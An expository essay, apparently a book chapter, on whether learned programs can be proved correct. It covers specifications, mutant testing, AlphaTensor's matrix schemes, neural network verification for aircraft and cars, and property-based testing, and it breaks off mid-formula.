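Networks learn from examples rather than equations. The philosopher Saul Kripke showed in 1982 how little a finite number of examples settles, using an invented operation called "quus":

quus(x, y) = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Kripke imagined a person who has only ever added numbers below 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. The person's earlier answers all fit a function called quus as well as addition, but quus gives 5 here instead of 125. Kripke asked what makes it true that the person meant addition all along.

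For a learned program, the simpler point that many functions can fit the same examples matters most. The test batch for the adder contained 65,536 examples, which left at least 983,040 input pairs untested. So at least 1,024<sup>983,040</sup> functions on ten-bit numbers fit all the examples. If the numbers can have any length, infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples. The extracted adder is itself rather like quus, because it matches ordinary addition when the sum is below 1,024 and returns something else otherwise.

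The two equations avoid this problem because they hold for every x and y. Kripke's sceptic would reply that people have also used "every" and "next number" only finitely many times, so those words might also mean something strange. A verifier cannot settle that doubt, because it applies fixed rules for these symbols, and its users have to accept those rules before they can learn anything from a proof.

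### Four more complete specifications

Many other functions have short lists of defining properties. Each of the four lists below has two clauses, and each of the last two columns gives a different function that would pass if one clause were missing. All numbers are whole and non-negative, and a and b are positive.

| Target function | First clause | Second clause | Passes without the first | Passes without the second |
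|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum m of x and y | m ≥ x and m ≥ y | m = x or m = y | Always return x | Return x + y |
| Sorted version of a list | Each value occurs as often as in the input | No value is smaller than the one before it | Return the empty list | Return the input unchanged |
| Integer square root r of n | r<sup>2</sup> ≤ n | n < (r + 1)<sup>2</sup> | Return n | Always return 0 |
| Greatest common divisor d of a and b | d divides a and b | No number greater than d divides both | Return a | Always return 1 |

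Completeness needs a separate proof in each case. For the square root, suppose two numbers r < s both satisfy the clauses. Then r + 1 ≤ s, so n < (r + 1)<sup>2</sup> ≤ s<sup>2</sup> ≤ n, which is impossible.

Completeness can also depend on the type of the input. The specification of sorting is complete for lists of numbers, but not for lists of people's records sorted by age. Two people of the same age can appear in either order, so several functions satisfy the specification.

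An article on the website of Hypothesis, the Python testing library, gives a similar example. Its target function takes a sorted list and a new value, and returns the earliest position where inserting the value keeps the list sorted. Three properties specify the function completely: the position exists, inserting the value there keeps the list sorted, and inserting it any earlier does not. Without the third property, a function could return any position that keeps the list sorted. For the list 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and the new value 1, there are five such positions, and only the earliest is correct.

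The article then tests a program that stops searching as soon as it finds an equal value. On that list it returns position 2 (counting from 0) instead of 1, so it violates the third property. But the tests usually have to run two to five times before they catch the error, because few random lists have repeated values in the right places. The article recommends an additional test that inserts the value and searches again, which should give the same position. This property is logically redundant in a complete specification, but testing it creates repeated values by design and finds the error fairly consistently.

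### Networks that return a common divisor

Neural networks can learn functions that satisfy one clause of a specification but not the other. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to predict the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers up to a million, written in various bases. In base 10, the network was right on 84.7% of random pairs. But when Charton tested the GCDs from 1 to 100 separately, the network got only 13 right.

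The two figures are compatible because small GCDs are common. Two random numbers have GCD k with probability about 6/(π<sup>2</sup>k<sup>2</sup>), which is 61% for k = 1. A program that always returned 1 would be right 61% of the time. The network for base 11 did only slightly better, with 61.8% accuracy and two correct GCDs.

The wrong answers followed a strict pattern. Each network had a list of GCDs that it could recognise, and for almost every pair (99.9%) it returned the largest number on its list that divided the true GCD. These are some of the answers in base 10:

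| True GCD | 3 | 7 | 8 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's answer | 1 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 16 |

A number that divides the GCD also divides both inputs, so the wrong answers were still common divisors, but not the greatest. A property-based test that checked only whether the output divides both inputs would have passed almost every answer, although 15.3% of the answers to random pairs were wrong. Also checking that no greater number divides both would have exposed the error on any pair with GCD 3.

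Charton attributes the list to how the numbers are written. In base 10, the last digits of a number determine whether 2, 4, 5 or 25 divides it. Divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits, so it is harder to learn. Networks did better in bases with more small prime factors, reaching 96.8% accuracy and 38 correct GCDs in base 420. Training on more small numbers raised the number of correct GCDs from 13 to 48 in base 10, and to 73 in the best base. The errors still followed the same pattern. For example, networks output 7 when the GCD was 49 and 27 when it was 81. Making large GCDs more frequent in training as well brought the best networks to 91 correct GCDs.

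When Charton made all the GCDs from 1 to 100 equally common in training, the network's answers often stopped being common divisors. In one base-10 experiment, accuracy on random pairs was 81% after 266 rounds of training and 6% after 267. Between those rounds, the network's most frequent answer for pairs with GCD 1 changed from 1 to 19. The network also answered 66 whenever the GCD was 2. These outputs violate the first clause in the table of specifications but satisfy the second, since no number greater than 19 divides two numbers whose GCD is 1, for example.

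According to Charton, the networks in both experiments sort pairs into groups by the divisors they can recognise, and usually give one answer for a whole group. With natural frequencies, the most common GCD in a group is the smallest one, which divides all the others. With equal frequencies, no GCD in a group is more common than the others, and the network's answer for the group keeps changing during training.

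A base-1,000 network trained in the second way eventually got 95 of the 100 GCDs right by Charton's count. But it was right for only 43% of pairs with GCD 1. The only common divisor of such a pair is 1, so its answers for the other 57% were not common divisors.

### Searching for missing properties with mutants

Braquehais and Runciman built FitSpec, a tool that helps users check whether a list of properties is complete for a function written in Haskell. It starts from a working version of the function and produces mutants, altered copies that return a different result for a few inputs. It then tests each mutant against the properties. A mutant that passes all the tests appears to satisfy every property, so the list is probably missing something. FitSpec counts the mutants that pass and shows the user the simplest one.

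The sorting experiment used five properties. The output had to be in order, have the same length as the input, contain the same values (expressed as two equivalent properties), and start with the smallest value. Three of 4,000 mutants survived. The simplest turned the list 0, 0, 1 into 0, 1, 1, which is in order, has three elements and contains the same two values. None of the properties required each value to occur as often in the output as in the input. When that requirement was added, no mutant survived, and the properties about length and containing the same values became redundant.

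Their first properties for a library of set operations had a similar gap. The properties required `deleteS` to remove the given element from a set but didn't require it to keep the others, and a surviving mutant revealed the omission. FitSpec can also reveal a conflict between the properties and the original function. It once reported that a library function violated its properties, and the cause was an old bug that Runciman had introduced.

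With very few possible functions, the method can prove completeness. There are only 64 ways to choose a function for "not" and one for "and" on true and false. FitSpec tried the 63 wrong choices against seven properties, and none survived. Smaller selections also turned out to be complete, such as these three:

not (not p) = p

p and p = p

p and (not p) = false

The first equation leaves only negation and the identity function as candidates for "not". The second and third equations contradict each other if "not" is the identity, so "not" must be negation. Those two equations then give the value of "and" for all four input pairs. Commutativity and associativity follow from these values, and neither law appears in any of the four smallest selections.

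For functions with infinitely many inputs, a report of no survivors can be badly wrong, because FitSpec's mutants differ from the original on only finitely many inputs. For example, sorting a list with an extra element x gives the same result as sorting the list first and then inserting x in its place. FitSpec reported this property alone as apparently complete, but a function that sorts correctly and then adds the largest possible value to the end of every list also satisfies it. The property relates longer lists to shorter ones without fixing the result for the empty list, just as f(x, y + 1) = f(x, y) + 1 leaves f(x, 0) open.

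This kind of test would also give a misleading result for the three laws of addition. Suppose a mutant f differs from addition on only finitely many pairs, and returns c instead of a + b for one of them. Choose z so large that f adds correctly whenever the second number is at least z. Associativity requires f(f(a, b), z) to equal f(a, f(b, z)). The left side is c + z and the right side is a + b + z, so c would have to equal a + b, which it doesn't. Every such mutant therefore violates associativity, and with enough tests FitSpec would report no survivors, even though the maximum and XOR also satisfy all three laws. FitSpec lets users add their own mutants for such cases, but the user must first think of the maximum or XOR.

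## Does the proof presuppose the function?

Two equations are enough to define addition, but whoever writes them down already knows what addition is. Mayer's question about the adder suggests a general argument against proving learned programs correct:

1. A proof that a program computes a function f needs a statement that f satisfies and no other function does.
2. Anyone who has such a statement already knows f.
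3. A proof is therefore possible only where nobody needed the learned program.

Mayer did not go this far, but the conclusion is true for the adder. Michaud and colleagues had Dafny's `+` before they trained anything, and nobody needed another way to add ten-bit numbers. Whether it is true in other cases depends largely on what it means to "know" a function.

### Four ways to know a function

A person may know a function's complete table of values, or an algorithm that produces any value on request. They may instead know a definition that settles every value, whether or not anybody can work it out, or a way to check a proposed output without having produced it.

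People often have one of these without the others. For example, we can clearly define a function that returns 1 if a program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm computes it. We can also clearly define the smallest number of multiplications needed to multiply two 3 × 3 tables of numbers. A method with 23 multiplications has existed for decades, but nobody knew whether 23 was the minimum when Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) reviewed the problem in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*. Conversely, almost anyone can recognise a correct label for a photograph of a cat, but nobody has a definition of what makes the label correct.

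The premise that anyone who can state f knows f is true if "know" means "have a definition". But then the conclusion doesn't follow, because a person with a definition may still lack an algorithm, or a fast one, and a learned program could supply it. If "know" means "have a good algorithm", the conclusion follows but the premise is false.

### Faster matrix multiplication

Matrix multiplication is a good test, because its definition is old and researchers are still finding better algorithms. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. If A and B are two n × n matrices, the entry in row i and column j of their product C is

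c<sub>ij</sub> = a<sub>i1</sub>b<sub>1j</sub> + a<sub>i2</sub>b<sub>2j</sub> + … + a<sub>in</sub>b<sub>nj</sub>

This is a complete specification, and it also serves as an algorithm. For two 2 × 2 matrices it takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

```
p1 = a11 (b12 - b22)            c11 = p5 + p4 - p2 + p6
p2 = (a11 + a12) b22            c12 = p2 + p1
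p3 = (a21 + a22) b11            c21 = p6 + p3
p4 = (a12 - a22) (b21 + b22)    c22 = p5 + p7 + p1 - p3
p5 = (a11 + a22) (b11 + b22)
p6 = a22 (b21 - b11)
p7 = (a21 - a11) (b11 + b12)
```

Few people would guess what these lines compute, but school algebra is enough to check them. For `c12`, the sum of `p2` and `p1` multiplies out to a<sub>11</sub>b<sub>22</sub> + a<sub>12</sub>b<sub>22</sub> + a<sub>11</sub>b<sub>12</sub> − a<sub>11</sub>b<sub>22</sub>. The a<sub>11</sub>b<sub>22</sub> terms cancel, leaving a<sub>11</sub>b<sub>12</sub> + a<sub>12</sub>b<sub>22</sub>, which matches the definition.

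Saving one multiplication in eight matters because the entries can themselves be matrices. Strassen's scheme multiplies large matrices by splitting each into four blocks, then splitting those blocks again, and it saves multiplications at every level. The number of operations for N × N matrices then grows like N<sup>2.81</sup> instead of N<sup>3</sup>.

The same kind of check works for every scheme of this form. Number the entries of each matrix from 1 to n<sup>2</sup>. Multiplication number r in a scheme takes a weighted sum of the entries of A, with weights u<sub>r,i</sub>, times a weighted sum of the entries of B, with weights v<sub>r,j</sub>. Each output entry c<sub>k</sub> is a weighted sum of these products, with weights w<sub>r,k</sub>. Multiplying everything out gives a coefficient for every term a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub> in every c<sub>k</sub>. The scheme is correct for all matrices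 if

Σ<sub>r</sub> u<sub>r,i</sub> v<sub>r,j</sub> w<sub>r,k</sub> = T<sub>ijk</sub> for all i, j and k,

where T<sub>ijk</sub> is 1 if the definition of c<sub>k</sub> contains the term a<sub>i</sub>b<sub>j</sub>, and 0 if it doesn't. For 4 × 4 matrices this makes 16<sup>3</sup> = 4,096 equations, which a computer checks almost instantly. They prove the scheme correct for infinitely many pairs of matrices, and T comes straight from the definition.

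Fawzi and colleagues built AlphaTensor, a system that searches for such schemes by playing a game based on this identity. The game starts with T, a three-dimensional array of zeros and ones. In each move, the player chooses the weights for one multiplication and subtracts that multiplication's contribution from the array. If every entry reaches zero, the contributions add up to T, so the moves form a correct scheme. The player loses a point for each move, so a good player uses few multiplications. A neural network learns to pick promising moves. According to Google DeepMind, the company behind it, AlphaTensor began with no knowledge of existing multiplication algorithms.

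Finding a short scheme is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. In most of the interesting games, AlphaTensor chooses from more than 10<sup>12</sup> possible moves at each step. Rebuilding T from a finished scheme is easy by comparison.

AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score well. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, had it improve a program that searches for multiplication schemes. The two systems lowered several counts that had stood for years:

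| Matrices | Arithmetic | From the definition | Previous best | New count | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | modulo 2 | 64 | 49 | 47 | AlphaTensor |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | ordinary | 100 | 80 | 76 | AlphaTensor |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | complex numbers | 64 | 49 | 48 | AlphaEvolve |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 | complex numbers | 84 | 66 | 63 | AlphaEvolve |

As with the adder, the kind of arithmetic is part of the specification. The scheme with 47 multiplications satisfies the 4,096 equations only modulo 2, where 1 + 1 is 0, so it does not carry over to ordinary numbers. Both AlphaEvolve schemes used complex numbers, but *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) gives a change of coordinates that makes their weights rational without changing the number of multiplications. The paper also points to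 an earlier announcement of a result similar to AlphaEvolve's 48, so AlphaEvolve's claim to be first is open to dispute.

*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to ω, the smallest exponent for which multiplying two N × N matrices takes roughly N<sup>ω</sup> steps. AlphaEvolve rewrites an optimisation program, and each version runs for about five hours and outputs an upper bound on ω. The researchers then round the solution to exact fractions and recheck every constraint without rounding errors, so they don't need to trust the rewritten program.

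These cases show that a known definition can still leave something to discover. Novikov and colleagues write that the human defines "What?" and the system figures out "How?". But neither system directly supports Tegmark's plan, because nobody trained a network on examples of matrix products and then extracted an algorithm from its weights. The definition guided the search from the start, and the network in AlphaTensor only suggests moves.

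### Proving that two programs agree

Thibault Gauthier and Josef Urban of the Czech Technical University have worked on a case closer to the adder, in which programs come from examples and the proof comes later. Their examples are the entries of the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which lists the first terms of more than 350,000 sequences. Their system starts from scratch, proposes short programs, keeps those that reproduce the listed terms, and trains on them. It has found programs for more than 130,000 sequences.

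An early discovery, from *Learning Program Synthesis for Integer Sequences from Scratch* (2022), is the formula

((x × x!) mod (x + 1)) mod 2

It returns 1 exactly when n = x + 1 is prime. By Wilson's theorem, if n is prime, (n − 1)! leaves the remainder n − 1 when divided by n, and multiplying by n − 1 again leaves the remainder 1. If n is composite and greater than 4, it divides (n − 1)!, so the remainder is 0. For n = 4, 3 × 3! = 18 leaves the remainder 2, which the final "mod 2" turns into 0. This last step doesn't change the result for any other n.

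The definition of a prime taught in school doesn't involve factorials, so someone who knows it can still be surprised by the formula and want a proof. The formula is useless as an algorithm for large numbers because factorials grow so quickly, but it shows that a definition and a learned program can differ enough for a proof to be informative.

The usual way to state such a theorem is to compare the new program with a reference implementation, which may be slow. Gauthier and Urban (2025), in *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch*, tried to do this automatically. For each of 16,197 sequences they took the smallest and the fastest program that their system had found, and asked for a proof that the two agree on every whole number. For the triangular numbers 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, the small program adds up the numbers from 1 to x in a loop, and the fast one computes (x<sup>2</sup> + x)/2. Both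 give 0 for x = 0. If they agree for x, the loop next adds x + 1, and

(x<sup>2</sup> + x)/2 + (x + 1) = ((x + 1)<sup>2</sup> + (x + 1))/2,

so they agree for x + 1 too.

Automated solvers are poor at finding the right statement for such an induction. Gauthier and Urban trained a network to suggest sets of candidate statements, gave the solver Z3 a fifth of a second to attempt a proof with each set, and added the successes to the training data. This method proved 5,565 of the equalities, about a third, compared with 2,265 for three standard solvers given a minute per problem. Hand-written rules for choosing the induction brought the total to 6,351.

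Such a proof shows that the two programs agree on later terms. It doesn't show that they compute the intended sequence, because the same system found both from the same listed terms, and both could continue the sequence in the same wrong way. To rule this out, a person has to prove that one of the programs meets the sequence's definition, as the 2022 paper proposed for the primes.

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. For any program P, let Q be the program that takes a number x, runs P for x steps, and returns 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. Q returns 0 for every x if and only if P never stops. An algorithm that could always tell whether two programs compute the same function could therefore compare Q with a program that always returns 0 and decide whether P ever stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for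 every P.

This limits general methods, but proofs about particular programs are still possible. If there are finitely many inputs, as for the ten-bit adder, a computer can in principle compare the two programs' outputs on every input. Straight-line programs, which have no loops or branches, are also easier to prove equivalent. In *Self-Supervised Learning to Prove Equivalence Between Straight-Line Programs via Rewrite Rules* (2021), a model proposes a series of small legal changes to turn one program into the other. A successful series proves that the programs are equivalent, but they may still be equivalent if the search fails.

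### Laws found after training

People can also state the function after training, by extracting a program, studying its behaviour, and then writing down what it computes.

Several tools run a program to find properties it may satisfy. Daikon records the values of the program's variables and reports relations that held every time. QuickSpec and Speculate do something similar for functions written in Haskell. Braquehais (2017), in *Tools for Discovery, Refinement and Generalization of Functional Properties by Enumerative Testing*, describes how Speculate builds expressions of increasing size from the functions it is given, evaluates them on many inputs, and groups those that always give the same results. Each pair of expressions in a group suggests a possible equation. Speculate also looks for inequalities and for equations that hold only under a condition. Braquehais calls the results "surprisingly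 accurate in practice, despite an inherent uncertainty in principle". The uncertainty arises because the results rest on tests.

If someone ran such a tool on the extracted adder together with the successor function, it could plausibly propose the two equations that define addition. A person who saw these would recognise addition modulo 1,024 and could use a verifier to prove both equations for all inputs. They would have learned that an unfamiliar program performs a familiar operation, but they could not have recognised the operation without already knowing addition.

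Laws inferred from a program's own behaviour cannot show that it is the intended program. Braquehais gives the example of a faulty sorting function that takes the first value in a list and puts the sorted smaller values before it and the sorted larger values after it. Values equal to the first one go in neither group, so duplicates disappear. The function passes three ordinary tests, on the empty list and on 1, 2, 3 in forward and reverse order. It also satisfies a law that a tool might well find: sorting a list joined to a copy of itself gives the same result as sorting the list once.

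A correct sorting function violates this law, because sorting 1, 1 should give 1, 1. But returning each value once, in order, is also a sensible operation, and a programmer who wanted that would accept both the function and the law. A reader can't tell from the function or the law which of the two operations the programmer had in mind.

Any program satisfies the laws that an error-free tool derives from it, whether the program is right or wrong, so a proof of those laws cannot show that the program is right. A person has to compare the laws with what they wanted. If nobody recognises the operation, a proof can still establish that the program fits its new description, which may be interesting mathematics, but it cannot establish that the training examples came from that function.

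### Networks that nobody can specify

People use neural networks for many tasks that they can give examples of but can't define. For example, nobody can write down, in terms of pixel values, which images show a cat, and the only reference implementation is human judgement. The circularity argument largely holds for these tasks, because anyone who could write the definition might not have needed the network.

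Researchers prove other things about such networks. The most common is robustness, which means that small changes to an input cause only small changes to the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define it for a network f around a given input x̂ as

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ, for all x,

where ε and δ are small numbers and the bars measure distance. A network that gives the same answer to every image is perfectly robust. So is one that calls a particular cat a dog, provided that it also calls all the nearby images dogs. Like commutativity, robustness compares outputs only with each other. It becomes informative about correctness when a person supplies the right label for x̂, and even then only for images very close to it.

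Engineers can say more about the intended function when the inputs have a physical meaning. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers built a prototype of it from 45 small networks. Each network receives measurements such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict (no need to turn), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The prototype gives the advice with the lowest score.

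In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Each network has 300 units that return their input if it is positive and 0 if it isn't. Once each unit's case is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, and the standard simplex method can decide whether any input violates a property. But 300 units have 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of cases, so Reluplex starts without fixing the cases, repairs units whose values are inconsistent, and tries the two cases separately only when repairs to the same unit keep failing. It often had to do this for only about a tenth of the units before the cases of the rest were settled.

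| Situation | Required advice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Holds for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| Similar to the above | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Holds for 1 network, fails for 35 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Both hold for all 42 networks tested |
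| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Holds for the network tested |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer for the network tested |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | Fails for the network tested |

The other four-digit totals of computing hours that one might fear did not arise, but the first row alone took about 110 hours.

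People had to judge each of the two failures individually because they had no definition of good advice. When "clear of conflict" had the worst score in 35 networks, the researchers decided that this was acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even for distant aircraft, so the property was at fault. The failure in the last row exposed an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table of advice that the engineers used for comparison, and they planned to retrain the network.

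The properties also don't come close to determining the advice. A network that always recommended a strong right turn would satisfy both properties about aircraft directly ahead and the one about aircraft approaching from the left. Katz and colleagues did not prove that following the advice prevents collisions, and named this as future work.

People can also look for properties of these networks after training. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method that examines which units are on or off for different inputs. It yielded 3,600 proven properties of the inputs from one ACAS Xu network, and these helped to reveal behaviour that experts had not written down. As with the sorting function, the proofs showed what the network does but not whether it should do it. The experts judged that themselves, and confirmed that the new properties made sense.

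Cordeiro and colleagues call statements of this kind "properties" rather than "specifications" because, they say, the word "specification" implies that a sufficiently general language exists for writing one, and the field lacks such a language. The standard format, VNN-LIB, can refer to only one network at a time and cannot refer to the units inside it. Newer languages remove some of these limits.

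A better language would not solve the whole problem, according to the same paper. A specification should cover the inputs that a network will receive in use, such as real photographs, and leave out meaningless patterns of pixels. In most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set. Researchers usually replace it with small regions around the training examples, so the specification still depends on those examples.

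### Safety from a partial property

The best reply to the circularity argument is that a useful proof often doesn't need to determine the function. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues start from a program that is missing some unknown function, and train a network to fill the gap. They want to prove something about the whole program, rather than prove that the network has found the right function.

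Their example is a car on a straight road six metres wide, in a crosswind. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre of the road with an error of at most 0.25, and the wind speed changes by at most 1 in each time step. A network reads the current measurement x and the previous one y, and outputs a change in sideways velocity, c(x, y). The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road. The proof has three parts:

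1. Any controller with a certain property keeps the car on the road.
2. Any network that meets a matching condition on its own scaled numbers gives a controller with that property.
3. The trained network meets the condition.

The property of the controller is

|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever x and y are both between −3.25 and 3.25.

If the car kept drifting as before, its next measurement would be about x + (x − y) = 2x − y. The controller has to cancel this drift to within 1.25. Sensor errors can distort 2x − y by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the change in the wind can push the car by at most 1. The car therefore ends the next step less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, which is still on the road. Its next measurement lies within 3.25 of the centre, so the same reasoning applies to the following step.

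For any two measurements, the output may lie anywhere in a band 2.5 wide, so infinitely many controllers have the property. Nobody has to know which is best or which one the network has learned. Daggitt and colleagues prove the first part in Agda, a proof assistant, and use a network verifier for the third.

This refutes the circularity argument as an objection to safety proofs. The argument concerns proofs that a program computes a particular function, whereas a safety proof only has to show that the car's controller is good enough. The safety proof does require a definition of the outcome, here a distance from the centre of the road, and a model of the car, the wind and the sensor.

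Mayer's doubts about the physical world apply to that definition. He asked how a specification could refer to a human at all, which he called the pointers problem. He thought a system with a model of the world that people could read might make this possible, but said no such system existed in 2023. For a car with a camera, the difficulty already arises in specifying the network. A property that protects pedestrians would have to begin with "for every image that contains a pedestrian", and people train networks to recognise such images because they cannot define them.

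## Why property-based tests tend to repeat the code they test

Mayer worried that for functions people can specify, such as addition, the specification would accidentally repeat the program, as he thought property-based tests often do. This is a real problem, and people who work on these testing tools have studied how it arises and how to avoid it.

### An expected value for a random list

To write a property-based test, a programmer supplies a property and a description of the allowed inputs. A testing tool then generates random inputs, runs the program on each and checks the property. QuickCheck, the Haskell tool that began this style of testing, tries 100 inputs by default. If an input violates the property, the tool shrinks it, meaning it looks for a simpler input that still fails.

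John Hughes, who co-invented QuickCheck, explains property-based testing in *How to Specify It!* (2020) with a function that reverses a list. He first demonstrates shrinking on a false property, that reversing a list leaves it unchanged. When QuickCheck finds a list that violates the property, it removes elements and moves numbers towards zero as long as the failure persists. A list needs at least two different elements to violate this property, so QuickCheck nearly always reports the list 0, 1, whatever list it found first.

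An ordinary test of `reverse` applies it to 1, 2, 3 and compares the result with 3, 2, 1. With a random list, the programmer can't write down the answer in advance, so the test has to compute it. But a function that computes the reverse of any list is a reverse function. Hughes calls repeating the code in the test the most obvious approach to writing properties, but objects that it takes a lot of work, because the copy may be as complex as the original. He also objects that it has little value, because a programmer who misunderstood the task the first time will probably repeat the mistake in the test. Slides for a Princeton programming course show the same problem with addition. They have only a comment in place of the expected value of `add(x,y)`, saying that computing it needs `add(x,y)`.

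Testers call the general difficulty the oracle problem, an oracle being any means of deciding whether an output is right. Elaine Weyuker gave it a classic treatment in 1982. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it, or if finding the right answer by other means takes too much effort. One remedy she discussed was to write a second program independently and compare the two. Another is to check something about the output that doesn't require knowing the right answer, and Hughes does this for `reverse`. In Python, with the Hypothesis library, his property looks like this:

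```
@given(lists(integers()))
def test_reverse(xs):
    assert reverse(reverse(xs)) == xs
```

This test doesn't repeat the code of `reverse`, but it also passes if `reverse` returns its input unchanged, a mistake that the ordinary test on 1, 2, 3 would catch.

Two other properties would leave only the correct function. Writing + for joining lists, they are

reverse([x]) = [x]

reverse(xs + ys) = reverse(ys) + reverse(xs)

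The do-nothing function satisfies the first equation, and a function that always returns the empty list satisfies the second. To satisfy both, a function must move the first element of a list to the end and treat the rest in the same way. Following those steps amounts to running the slow version of `reverse` found in many textbooks, just as the two equations that define addition can be used to add by counting. So Mayer has a point about complete specifications of this kind, because they can be run as programs. Whether such a program is useless as a test depends on how much it resembles the one being tested.

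### Five kinds of property

Hughes's main example is a binary search tree, which stores values under keys. Each node holds a key and its value, with smaller keys in its left branch and larger ones in its right, so a search can ignore one branch at every step. The program has operations to create an empty tree, insert a key with its value, delete a key, merge two trees (`union`) and look up a key (`find`). Hughes writes five kinds of property for it.

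Validity properties check an invariant, here that every tree an operation returns has its keys in the right order. They are easy to write but very weak, since a program whose operations always returned the empty tree would satisfy them all. Hughes also checks the random input trees. The test tool builds these with `insert`, so a bug he planted in `insert` made `delete` and `union` appear faulty too, because they were receiving broken trees.

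Postconditions relate the result of one call to its inputs. After a key is inserted, for example, a search must find the new value under that key and the old values under all the others. The postcondition for `find` is more awkward to check. `find` should return the right value if the tree contains the key and no value otherwise, but checking this on a random tree requires working out whether the key is there, which is what `find` does.

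Hughes avoids repeating the code by constructing trees for which he knows what `find` should return. If the test has just inserted a key, `find` must return the inserted value, and if it has just deleted the key, `find` must return nothing. These two cases cover every tree, because inserting a key and value that are already present changes nothing, and neither does deleting an absent key. Hughes tests this coverage with a further property. However, this approach makes the test depend on other parts of the same program. If `insert`, `delete` and `find` all swapped left and right, their mistakes would cancel out and the first two properties would still hold.

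A metamorphic property compares the results of two related calls without specifying what either should return. One such property was that inserting two keys in either order gives the same tree. QuickCheck refuted it twice. If the keys are equal, the later value replaces the earlier one, so the order matters. Even if the keys are different, the two trees can have the same contents but different shapes. The program was right both times, so Hughes corrected the property. He wrote 16 metamorphic properties in all.

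Inductive properties relate a call to a call on a smaller input. Two of them determine the contents of every union:

union(empty, t) = t

union(insert(k, v, t), u) = insert(k, v, union(t, u))

where "=" in the second line means "has the same contents as". The pattern is that of the two equations for addition, with the empty tree in place of 0 and an insertion in place of "+ 1". As with addition, the argument works only if these steps can build every value. Hughes tests this separately on trees that `delete` and `union` return, because his random trees, which come from insertions, could never reveal an exception.

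The remaining kind is the model-based property, which compares the program with a simpler one. The postcondition that compares the learned adder with Dafny's `+` has this form. Hughes converts a tree into a sorted list of keys and values. Inserting into the tree and then converting it must give the same list as converting the tree first and then inserting into the list. One such property for each operation completely specifies the tree's contents. Hughes's first attempt was wrong here too. The library's list insertion keeps duplicate keys, so the model has to delete the old entry before inserting the new one.

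### Eight planted bugs

To compare the kinds of property, Hughes made eight faulty versions of the program. In one, `insert` throws away the existing tree. In another, `delete` returns only the part of the tree below the deleted key. Two versions of `union` make false assumptions about how the keys of the two trees are ordered, and a third sometimes keeps the wrong value when both trees contain the same key. He then measured how many random tests each property needed to detect a bug, repeating each measurement 1,000 times. He excluded one bug from these measurements, which corrupted the test inputs.

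| Kind of property | Properties | Bugs missed by all of them | Effectiveness | Mean tests to detect a bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 4 | 5 of 8 | 38% | not measured |
| Postcondition | 5 | 0 | 79% | 77 |
| Metamorphic | 16 | 0 | 90% | 56 |
| Model-based | 5 | 0 | 100% | 5.8 |

The effectiveness figures come from slides that Hughes prepared on the same work. Each figure is the number of bugs a property found divided by the number of bugs in the operations it uses. For example, the property that `find` returns a newly inserted value found two of the three bugs in `insert`. Hughes did not score the inductive properties as a separate group.

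Individual properties varied widely around these averages. The slowest metamorphic property took an average of 714 tests to find a bug, and the slowest model-based one took 9.8. Even two logically equivalent properties of `union` differed on the same bug, with the postcondition needing 50 tests and the model-based property 8.4. The model-based property compares the whole contents of the merged tree, whereas the postcondition looks up one random key, which is often one the bug didn't affect.

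The best properties in the experiment come closest to a second implementation, which counts against treating "don't repeat the code" as an absolute rule. They work because a list is much simpler than a tree. A list has no left and right branches to confuse, so the false assumptions in the two versions of `union` have no counterpart in the list model. These properties can still miss a misunderstood requirement. If both trees contain the same key, `union` should keep the value from the first tree. A programmer who believed it should keep the second would make the same mistake in both the tree and the list, and every test would pass.

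Hughes recommends models when time is short, but prefers metamorphic properties if a model would be complex or so similar to the program that both would probably share bugs. The person who wrote the properties also chose the eight bugs, all in one small program, so the results can't establish a general ranking. The reason for the ranking is more convincing than the percentages.

### Independently written versions

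If nobody can find a simpler program, a second one of the same complexity might still help, provided its author makes different mistakes. N-version programming relies on this assumption. Several teams write the same program from the same specification, and a voting system accepts the majority's answer.

If each of two programs fails on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail together on only one input in a million. But some inputs may be harder than others for everybody. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. For two versions written separately and a random input,

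P(both fail) = E[θ<sup>2</sup>] = (E[θ])<sup>2</sup> + Var(θ),

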